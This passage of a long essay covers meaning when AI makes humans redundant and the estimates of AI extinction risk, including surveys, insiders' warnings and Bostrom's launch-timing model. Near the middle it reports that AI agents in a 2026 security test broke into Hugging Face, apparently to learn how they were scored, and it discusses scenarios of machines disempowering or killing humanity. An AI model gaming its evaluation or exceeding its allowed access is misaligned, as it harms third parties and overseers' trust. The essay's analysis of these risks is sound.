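The writer Scott Alexander finds some of this gimmicky. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he describes a scheme from the book in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has somebody to save. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how much beauty or pleasure would make up for a given loss of purpose. A reader can accept all five rings and still prefer a harder, more useful life.

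### Games, achievement and the experience machine

The philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a world of games decades before Bostrom. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" and argued that people in a perfect world would have nothing else to do. Two characters grow bored there. One wants to build houses and the other wants to discover scientific truths, although everyone has a house and computers hold all the answers. They can still build by hand and investigate without looking up the answers, but Suits thinks they are then playing games. He ends by worrying that most people wouldn't find life worth living unless they believed they were doing something useful.

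Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) helps explain why such efforts could be more than a pastime. On her account, an achievement is a difficult process that competently brings about some result. The difficulty depends on how much effort the person needs, so it doesn't shrink because a machine can do the same thing easily. Runners are still proud to finish a marathon in four hours, though a car can cover the distance in half an hour. But the result usually matters too. A scientist who develops a vaccine achieves more than one who works it out again for fun, so people would lose some of the greatest achievements and keep the rest.

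AI could hide this loss from people. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could make someone feel they were writing a great novel while they floated in a tank. He thought people would have good reason to refuse it, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. An AI might offer a milder version by letting adults believe that the world depended on their work, as a parent lets a small child "help" with the baking. If Nozick is right, those adults would be missing something even if they never found out that their work wasn't needed.

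People's reactions to Nozick's machine depend on how the question is framed. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to suppose they had been living in such a machine all along. About half or more chose to stay, depending on what he told them about their real life outside. Some of people's reluctance to enter the machine may therefore come from attachment to the life they already have.

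John Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) builds on Suits and Nozick. Danaher welcomes the end of paid work but worries that automation will cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. He considers two responses. In a cyborg utopia, people merge with technology to keep up with it. In a virtual utopia, which he prefers, they stop competing for practical results and devote themselves to games and other invented pursuits. A chess match in a café counts as virtual even though no computer is involved, because little outside the game depends on who wins.

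A writer on another online forum rejects that retreat and wants AI that amplifies human thinking without having a will of its own. The writer thinks even a perfectly obedient superhuman agent would be a catastrophe, because it matters that people make discoveries themselves, not only that the discoveries get made. Such a partnership is hard to keep equal. In chess, for example, adding a human partner now only makes the machine play worse.

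### Chess after the machines won

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and today a phone can beat any human player. People kept playing anyway, and Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, helped by the pandemic and a hit television series. Machines' superiority didn't destroy interest in the game, though the membership figure doesn't show that it helped.

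The rules against computers matter a great deal. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, allows computers, and nearly every game at the top level now ends in a draw. Alexander doubts that sport would survive perfect knowledge. He asks who would watch a weightlifter if a computer could predict from her genes and training exactly how much she would lift. Chess offers a partial answer, because a program can show spectators the best move in almost any position, but nobody knows whether the player will find it.

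Some players do lose heart. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, lost four of five games to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. When he retired three years later, he said that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated", which suggests that being the best was part of why he played.

We can't tell from chess whether a whole life of games would satisfy people, because most players also have jobs, families or studies, and play partly to rest from them.

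### Life without a job

In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time than before but borrowed only about half as many library books. Jahoda later argued that work gives people five things besides income, which *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment* lists as collective purpose, status, social contacts, activity and daily structure. Collective purpose, the sense of being useful to others, comes closest to being needed.

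*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of many studies and found that employed people reported more of all five than unemployed people did. People outside the labor force, a group that includes retirees and full-time parents, fell in between. A 2009 review by Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people and 16% of employed people.

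That gap of 18 percentage points doesn't measure the value of being needed, because unemployed people also lose income and status. Losing a job doesn't explain the whole gap either. *Do workers accumulate resources during continuous employment and lose them during unemployment* notes that people with worse mental health may be more likely to stay unemployed for a long time, and that many studies that followed people through long unemployment found very little further decline.

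Status seems to explain much of the unhappiness of unemployment. In 2014 the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb studied Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. Their work was no more needed than before, but they became more satisfied with their lives, probably because society no longer expected them to work. If no one had a job, the stigma of not working might vanish. In Marienthal, however, most families were out of work together, and many people still became discouraged. They were also very poor, so the village is a bad guide to a rich future.

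Retirement is a better comparison, since most retired people have an income and face no stigma. Best and Hill (2020), in *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, surveyed 558 people and found a lower sense of purpose among the fully retired than among workers, but no difference between the partly retired and workers. Such surveys can't show whether retirement lowers people's sense of purpose or whether people retire because they are ill or have lost interest. Best, Pfund and colleagues (2021), in *Older Adults Place Greater Importance on a Purposeful Retirement*, also note that some people's sense of purpose doesn't decline, and that some retirees don't consider a sense of purpose essential.

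*Purpose in Life in Older Adults* describes an analysis by Yemiscigil and colleagues that tried to isolate the effect of retirement on people's sense of purpose. It used the ages at which Americans become eligible for Social Security, because reaching them leads people to retire whatever their outlook on life. The analysis estimated that retirement increased people's sense of purpose, especially among poorer people. A woman who stops stacking shelves to look after her grandson, for example, may well feel more useful than she did at work.

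Her example also shows the limit of the evidence. Retirement studies suggest that people can live well without a paid job, but retirees still have grandchildren, neighbors and charities that need them. Nobody has studied a population that was rich and respected but not needed by anyone.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians already face the redundancy argument in practice. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a test that gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the problems, and the computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, responded to further advances with a declaration on September 11, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI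 can solve major problems, but argue that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

If they are right, machines can't take over all of mathematics, because an AI that proves a theorem for someone still can't understand it for them, unless it edits their brain, as in Bostrom's deep redundancy.

Tao explains in his essay why people confused the two goals for so long. After finding a proof, mathematicians had to check it, explain it, persuade colleagues to absorb it and work it into the textbooks. As long as proofs were scarce, finding one usually led to the rest, so solved problems were a fair measure of progress. AI may now produce proofs faster than people can digest them. Tao also sees a danger in explanations that read too smoothly, because readers can tell where the hard part is from a human author's apologies and laboriously rewritten paragraphs.

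Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, writes in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that mathematicians have different motivations. Some, himself included, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end. For them, AI takes away the goal itself. His research group in Cambridge had been studying how people find proofs in order to teach computers to do it, and he says the group lost one of its main motivations when language models succeeded without those insights.

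He does agree that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no cube is the sum of two other cubes (all of them positive whole numbers) and that the same is true of every higher power. He looked at the differences between successive cubes, and then at the differences between those:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125
7, 19, 37, 61
12, 18, 24
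6, 6

He found that for *n*th powers the last row is always constant and equal to *n*!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. This didn't prove the theorem, but when he met the topic again as a student, he understood it much better for having discovered it himself. He didn't know at the time that Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier.

Two of Grace's readers argued about this kind of experience. One felt that the beauty of discovery depends on exploring the unknown, and that technology that could supply the answer at once would spoil it. The other replied that almost everything a person can learn is already known to somebody else. Gowers's story partly supports both. Euler's proof took nothing away from what the boy learned, but the boy was hoping to solve a famous problem, and he might not have spent those happy hours on it if he could have asked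 for the answer.

Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for original "motivated explanations" as well as for proofs. That would preserve a useful job for mathematicians only while they explain better than AI does, and Tao's essay predicts that AI will improve considerably at this too. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is less worried. He argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have changed before, for instance with computer-assisted proofs, and that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what AI produces.

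If machines eventually did the interpreting too, professional mathematicians would be in the position of today's amateurs, who study the subject because they love it. Amateurs can get great satisfaction from a proof that is new to them, but few work on a single problem for ten years.

### Losing the ability to care

People also need certain abilities to find meaning, and those could fade. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned of human enfeeblement, in which people forget how to run their own civilization and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that the greater danger is losing the capacity to care, by which he means being involved in the world in such a way that things matter. He breaks this capacity down into four skills:

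- noticing things that deserve attention before calculating their use
- putting a vague concern into words
- committing oneself to a person or project without guarantees
- making and keeping promises with other people, and repairing things when they go wrong

All four need practice, and a very helpful AI takes away the chances to practice. A man who senses that something is wrong in his marriage might struggle for days to say what it is. If an AI writes to his wife for him, she gets a clearer letter, but he may not have worked out what he feels. Some people already have Claude write all their romantic messages. Rousse wants designers to build AI that helps people find their own words instead.

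People could also lose the habit of choosing goals. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) points out that having an accurate map doesn't determine where to go. A company that tells an AI to raise productivity has to decide whether that means more output per worker, better service or less burnout. If the AI always supplies a sensible goal, managers may stop asking what the company should be trying to do.

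Rousse's argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, so it is hard to say how fast these skills would fade, or whether raising children and quarreling with friends would be enough practice to keep them. His account also gives a reason for hope, which is that caring for something is never finished, because a friendship or a garden can always go better or worse. Even if machines solved every open problem, people would still have things to care for.

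### What depends on being needed

The redundancy argument is right about some sources of meaning and wrong about others, depending on whether an activity still gives people meaning once a machine can do it better.

| Source of meaning | Once a machine can do it better |
|---|---|
| Curing the sick or earning a family's living | Mostly disappears, because the result is the point |
| Being the first to discover something | Disappears when machines get there first |
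| Shaping a country's future | Disappears unless people keep real authority |
| Supporting a friend | Survives while the friend wants that person |
| Keeping up a tradition | Survives while its members want people to do it |
| Running a marathon or playing chess | Survives if the rules exclude shortcuts |
| Understanding a proof or enjoying music | Survives |

AI could also make people less needed as friends. Greenberg mentioned a friend who still preferred discussing her problems with him to discussing them with an AI, but said that this wasn't true of all her friends. Bostrom agreed that better AI companions would remove one way people help each other. Greenberg thought he would always care whether a companion was conscious, while Bostrom suspected that people would get used to not asking. Stewart holds that a machine without a body could act lovingly only as a strategy. Even if he is right,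 a lonely person might settle for that late at night, when no friend is awake.

People in a decorative role could have everything in the last four rows of the table, and for many, though not all, that would be enough for a meaningful life. One of Grace's readers wanted to live in a history "shaped by actual people", which music and sport would not provide. An amateur pianist might hardly notice that nobody needed her, but a surgeon who had spent thirty years learning to save lives would have to find something else to care about at fifty-five, and might take little comfort from the pianist's example.

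## Do these pictures simply assume that the future goes well?

An amateur pianist can be content without being needed only if she is alive, fed and left in peace. Comparing people to garden plants assumes that somebody tends the garden, and critics object that nobody has shown there will be a gardener. Even a gardener might not keep people safe, since gardeners pull up plants they didn't mean to grow.

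Some invented numbers show the structure of the objection. Suppose people have an 80% chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence and, if they survive, a 50% chance of keeping real power. The future most people hope for then has a probability of

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

People without power would depend on how the machines treated them. That treatment could, for example, be good in three of four possible outcomes.

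| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| People survive and keep power | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.4 |
| People survive in a comfortable decorative role | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 | 0.3 |
| People survive without power and live badly | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Extinction | 1 − 0.8 | 0.2 |

A description of life in the first two rows, however detailed, doesn't make the last two any less likely. This isn't a fault in *Deep Utopia*, because Bostrom openly states his assumption that the future goes well. It becomes a fault when someone uses such a description to argue for building the machines, because how good a future would be is not evidence that people will reach it.

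Lovelock can't use Bostrom's defense, because he was making a forecast. But he did give a reason for expecting people to survive.

### Would the machines need us?

Lovelock expected peace because he thought machines and living things would depend on each other. In *Novacene*, he writes that "initially at least, these inorganic beings will need us", along with the rest of the living world, to keep the Earth cool. He thought self-interest would make the machines "eager to maintain our species as collaborators". Herbert Girardet quotes both passages in *Gaia, cyborgs and the memory industry*, published in The Ecologist.

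The reasoning comes from the Gaia hypothesis, which Meehan Crist explains in a review of the book for the London Review of Books. According to Lovelock, the sun's output has grown by 20% over the past 3.5 billion years, enough to heat the Earth's surface to 50°C and sterilize it if living things had not kept it cool. In 1983 he and Andrew Watson simulated a planet of daisies to show how life could keep a planet cool without anybody planning it. Black daisies absorb heat, so they thrive while the planet is cold. As the sun brightens, white daisies spread and cool the planet by reflecting light. On Earth, tiny marine algae take carbon out of the air, and some of that carbon sinks to the seabed when they die.

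If the argument works, it gives the cyborgs a reason to protect daisies and algae, but not necessarily people. Crist doubts that the climate needs humans, and wonders whether the cyborgs would keep people out of nostalgia or a sense of humor. The argument could even count against people, since they are now the species doing most to warm the planet. A machine that wanted a cool Earth might prefer one with plenty of algae and far fewer people.

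The machines might not need the algae for long either. They would benefit from a cool planet, since Girardet notes that cooling can take around 40% of the energy a data center uses, but developers are already considering cold regions, the ocean floor and space as sites. Tom Chivers, who reviewed the book for UnHerd, asks what would stop machines this powerful from removing the atmosphere or turning the whole Earth into processors. Lovelock imagined a cooling system with no living parts, in which huge transmitters at the poles would beam junk mail into space. By his figures, the sun brightens by only about 0.006% in a million years, so the machines would have plenty of time to build one. He also thought that organic life would probably die out eventually, so "initially at least" is a serious qualification.

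A stronger reason than the climate for machines to need people is that people run the power stations, mines and chip factories. Machines that killed everyone this year would soon have no electricity. This dependence protects people only until robots can do the same work.

Chivers thinks Lovelock still imagines AIs with human minds, sharing our concerns and our impatience. Chivers believes doom, utopia and human zoos are all possible but not inevitable, because the result depends on how people build the machines and what people tell them to do. Lovelock once came close to this view, when he called letting adaptive computer systems evolve on military platforms "potentially the deadliest idea yet introduced" for replacing organic life. If some machines could turn out that deadly, peace isn't guaranteed just because humans and machines need each other.

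### Would sparing people cost almost nothing?

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* expects people to survive for a different reason, which is that a superintelligence could keep them comfortable for a tiny fraction of its resources. Sunlight gives an idea of how tiny. Suppose machines surround the sun with solar collectors but leave a gap so that light still reaches the Earth. If *r* is the Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the sun, the share of sunlight they give up is

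π*r*² ÷ 4π*d*² ≈ 1 ÷ 2,200,000,000.

A commenter on the essay repeats a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The same share of a $5 billion fortune is about $2, but its owner won't give you $2 just because you point out how little it is.

Yudkowsky's reply is right about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. Let *v* be the value it places on human survival and *c* the cost of allowing it. The AI spares people only if

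*v* > *c*.

If *v* is zero, even the smallest sacrifice is a reason not to bother. A builder who sees no value in a wildflower won't move a fence an inch to save it. The machines need to care less when the sacrifice is small, but they still have to care a little.

If they do, the comparison with billionaires is less convincing. Giving $2 to each of eight billion people would cost $16 billion, more than three times a $5 billion fortune, whereas there is only one humanity to save. Defenders of the essay add that people spend some money on endangered species and historical relics, and that a similar fraction of a superintelligence's resources would be more than enough for us. Their critic answers that humans also drove many species to extinction and treated indigenous peoples badly. He argues that wanting something isn't enough unless one wants it more than whatever conflicts with it.

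Even an AI that cared slightly about humanity might not save anyone now alive, because the way to preserve humanity that uses the fewest resources could be to let everyone die and recreate the species later from genetic data and internet archives. One defender of the essay concedes that this would kill the people living today but preserve the future of humanity. On the person-affecting view, this outcome would be hardly better than extinction.

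The claim that the machines would give up little by leaving people free also assumes that they already have an overwhelming advantage. While people could still switch them off or build a rival superintelligence, leaving people free would be a real danger to the machines. The essay accepts this and places the remaining risk of extinction in the period before AIs have that advantage.

### Why partial success might lead to a decorative role

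The essay predicts permanent disempowerment because keeping people comfortable would take far fewer resources than sharing power with them. A real share of power would include a real share of the billions of galaxies a civilization from Earth could reach. In an invented example, comfort might take 1 unit of resources and a real share of power 1,000,000.

| Value the AI places on humanity | Result |
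|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Extinction |
| Between 1 and 1,000,000 | People survive without power |
| More than 1,000,000 | People keep a real share of power |

The AI ends up in the first row if engineers fail completely and in the last row if they succeed completely. Almost any result in between leaves people alive but powerless, so disempowerment looks like the most likely result of partial success.

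However, a wide range can still have a low probability. If 60% of attempts produced an AI with no concern for people, extinction would be the most likely outcome no matter how wide the middle row was. The essay's evidence that some concern will survive is that AI models learn from human writing and may absorb human values from it, which it presents only as plausible. Concern also comes in different kinds, and some might not protect people. An AI that valued human laughter, for example, might be satisfied with recordings.

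### Predictions of doom make assumptions too

Pessimists face the same criticism. AI would kill everyone only if machines had goals that conflict with human survival and the ability to carry them out, and people failed to stop them in time. Anyone who treats this as the default assumes as much about machines' goals as Lovelock did.

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked researchers to rate, for each of 11 traits, how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have it in 2043 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Taking action to gain power was the only trait whose median rating was below an even chance. This is a difficulty for pessimists, because power-seeking is central to a well-known argument that AI could cause extinction. But a chance below even can still be large, and one such system might be enough to cause a disaster.

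Machines could also do great harm without any desire for power. Chivers describes a worst case in which a machine follows its instructions literally, in a way nobody predicted. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reported in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, which is far from a desire for power.

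Small disagreements about such assumptions can produce huge disagreements about the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, into several probabilities. It notes that, as far as is known, nobody has asked experts to estimate them. Suppose that extinction requires four events, each equally likely given the ones before.

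| Probability of each step | Probability of all four |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 41% |

Someone who thinks each step is fairly likely gets a figure 50 times higher than someone who thinks each step is fairly unlikely. The method is also biased toward low estimates, because splitting an event into enough steps can make almost anything look improbable, especially if the event could also happen in other ways.

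### What AI researchers estimated

Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction directly. They wrote to everyone they could find who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered $50 for a reply. About 15% took part, or 2,778 people. Nearly all of them got one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The questions differed in the cause or deadline they specified.

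| Cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. The answers are also hard to reconcile, because the median for the second probability is twice the median for the first. The second should be no higher, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could destroy humanity. Perhaps researchers found the disaster easier to imagine when the question named a cause.

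Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply to the survey. Katja Grace, who led it, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. That is a good answer, but she also admits that nobody knows how much of the 5% is literal extinction, and she sees some evidence that the share is low. A researcher who expected a 1% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of a permanent decorative role for humans might have answered 1% or 31%, depending on how they read the question.

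Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint, that worrying about speculative futures distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. That may be a reason to spend less time on extinction, but it doesn't show that the 5% estimate is too high.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. An OpenAI model solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in under three years. Researchers who misjudged progress in their own field by that much could also have overestimated or underestimated the danger.

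A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts knew little about the core ideas of AI safety, so skill at building AI doesn't guarantee that someone has studied how it might go wrong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a version of the first question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' figure. However, people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the wording differed slightly.

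Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported a new survey in which over half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 38% preferred faster progress. The questions differed, but the change suggests that researchers have become more worried.

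Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the first of the three questions to 241 language models and got a median estimate of 10%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the same range for human researchers was 0% to 70%. This agreement among the models is weak evidence, because they learned from many of the same texts. The models referred to surveys, researchers or other experts in 18% of their explanations, so they were probably repeating human opinion.

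### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger also said that current risks are low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026). Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees are generally the most concerned.

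Others were less specific. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who didn't know what probability he put on literal extinction but saw several ways that AI could go badly. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. People could survive a loss of control, so his warning isn't an estimate of the risk of extinction.

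VandeHei and Allen mention critics who think AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that suits them. Drake Thomas of Anthropic denied this and said he would give up all his shares in the company for a 1% better chance of survival. Anyone can say that, but Coxon did give up his job, which is hard to explain as marketing. The staff also see models that the public doesn't. VandeHei and Allen think it would be reckless to ignore these employees, but call their warnings "impossible to validate".

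The replies to Coxon are also a poor guide to what AI staff think in general, because a colleague who put the risk at 0.1% had little reason to reply.

### Why the numbers differ

The published figures often refer to different events with different deadlines. Scribner points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. The table combines several estimates from his article with estimates from the surveys and statements above. It also includes a figure that *The Economics of p(doom)* takes from Metaculus, a forecasting website.

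| Who | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction caused by AI | 2100 | About 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Dario Amodei | A catastrophic outcome | None | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | "Doom" | None | 10–20% |
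| Experts surveyed by MIT and the University of Queensland | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom" | None | 99.99% |

Some of these estimates don't conflict. An expert could expect a catastrophe by 2030 and still think humanity would survive it. But Hubinger and the Metaculus users do disagree, because his figure is over three times theirs and covers a much shorter period.

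How a question is asked can affect the answer even more than who answers it. AI Impacts describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers told some college graduates the odds of other unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to give the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of graduates asked the ordinary question. AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed, but the result suggests that many people have no firm number in mind.

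Nobody has a record of other civilizations that built superintelligence, so researchers can't estimate its risk the way insurers estimate the risk of a house fire, from data on millions of houses. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such risks is "really just making a wild guess", although he has given a figure himself.

Waiting won't settle the matter either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction in the next decade at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, and both seem equally credible today. If people are still here in ten years, the probability that the first forecaster was right will have fallen only from 50% to

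0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47%.

Better evidence would have to come from testing AI systems. Researchers could test, for example, whether an AI still protects people when doing so makes its own task harder, a small-scale test of whether *v* is greater than *c*. But they can test only today's systems, and Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that these cannot yet cause humanity to lose control. An AI that spares people while it has no power to harm them may not keep doing so once it gains that power.

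## Can a high risk of extinction be worth taking for people alive today?

Someone who accepts a high estimate of the risk might still want superintelligence, because everyone now alive will die anyway if medicine stays much as it is. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting if success would let people live far longer.

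Other writers, including Roman Yampolskiy, have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. A player with one bullet in six chambers has a 17% chance of dying and wins nothing by surviving. Bostrom prefers a comparison with heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary artery disease can expect to live only several more months without an operation. The surgery might kill him, but if it works, he gets many more years in better health. The size of the risk can't settle the matter alone, because a 17% risk that is foolish in roulette could be sensible in surgery. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

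He takes the person-affecting view throughout, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds or the chance that we live in a simulation. He had planned to analyze the impersonal view too, but left it for future work. He says the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

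Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country today. About 0.07% of those 20-year-olds die each year. If that rate stayed constant, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

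If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

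The table shows the highest risk worth taking under this formula. Bostrom calculates the last three rows, and the first two extend his formula to a life worse than today's, which life in a decorative role might be.

| Quality of life after launch | If people then live 1,400 years | If people then live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as good as now | 71% | None |
| Half as good | 94% | None |
| The same | 97% | 33% |
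| Twice as good | 98.6% | 67% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93% |

The 97% limit on acceptable risk depends almost entirely on how long people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would fall to 33%. If they had 1,400 years to live, a 71% risk would be justified even if their roles were merely decorative and they found life a tenth as good as it is now, because those years would be worth as much as 140 years of life today.

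Bostrom writes on his website that these considerations make it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the version he posted on LessWrong, he calls this only "plausible".

### What the later centuries are worth

The simple calculation gives a year of life in the 31st century as much weight as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3%, which means caring 3% less about each year than about the one before, just because it comes later. A life expectancy of 40 years is then worth

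1 ÷ (1/40 + 0.03) ≈ 18 years,

and one of 1,400 years is worth

1 ÷ (1/1,400 + 0.03) ≈ 33 years.

The longer life is now worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much, so the highest acceptable risk of extinction drops from 97% to 44%. Quality of life also matters far more. If life after launch were only half as good as it is now, even a launch with no risk would leave people worse off than not launching.

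People may also value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining life and tails kills them on the spot. He models this by valuing a life of *x* years at *x* to some power below 1. Studies in health economics typically find powers between 0.65 and 0.85, and he mostly uses 0.74. Without discounting, the limit is then

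1 − (40/1,400)^0.74 ≈ 93%.

The result changes a great deal with lower powers. The last column gives the highest risk of immediate death that the same person would accept to double their remaining years.

| Power | Limit for 1,400 years instead of 40 | Limit for 80 years instead of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 50% |
| 0.74 | 93% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 13% |

Bostrom's figure of 0.74 describes someone bold enough to take a 40% chance of dying today for 40 extra years. Anyone who would refuse a 20% chance is closer to the bottom row. Nobody knows whether a power that fits choices about ordinary lifespans also fits choices about living for centuries.

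Most of Bostrom's later results use a 3% discount rate, a power of 0.74 and a life twice as good after launch. With those values, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is about 61% if the only choice is between launching now and never launching.

### How long to wait

Developers could also launch later, when research might have made the machines safer. Bostrom compares waiting to postponing an operation in the hope of a better surgeon, at the risk of dying of the disease in the meantime.

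Let *p*₀ be the risk of extinction if the launch took place today, and let *r* be the rate at which research reduces it. If the risk shrinks by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105. A person who can expect a launch after *t* years then has a life expectancy of

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The part before the plus sign counts the years before launch. The rest multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

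(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

or immediately if the risk is already lower. With a tenth of the risk disappearing each year, this threshold is about 19%.

For example, suppose the risk of a failed launch today is 20%, and waiting a year lowers it to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die during that year. A fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the wait also causes a loss of about two points. The gain and loss nearly balance, and the best delay is only eight months.

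| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

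These are Bostrom's figures, except that he prints 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader who recalculated the results found the slip.

The longest delays occur when the risk is high and falls slowly. If it falls fast, a short wait is enough, and if it doesn't fall at all, waiting is pointless. In the top right entry, people launch at once despite a 95% risk because waiting wouldn't reduce it and the risk is still below the 97% limit.

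Discounting can lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on how good life after launch would be. In the next table, the assumed risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year.

| Discount rate | Life after launch only longer | Longer and twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

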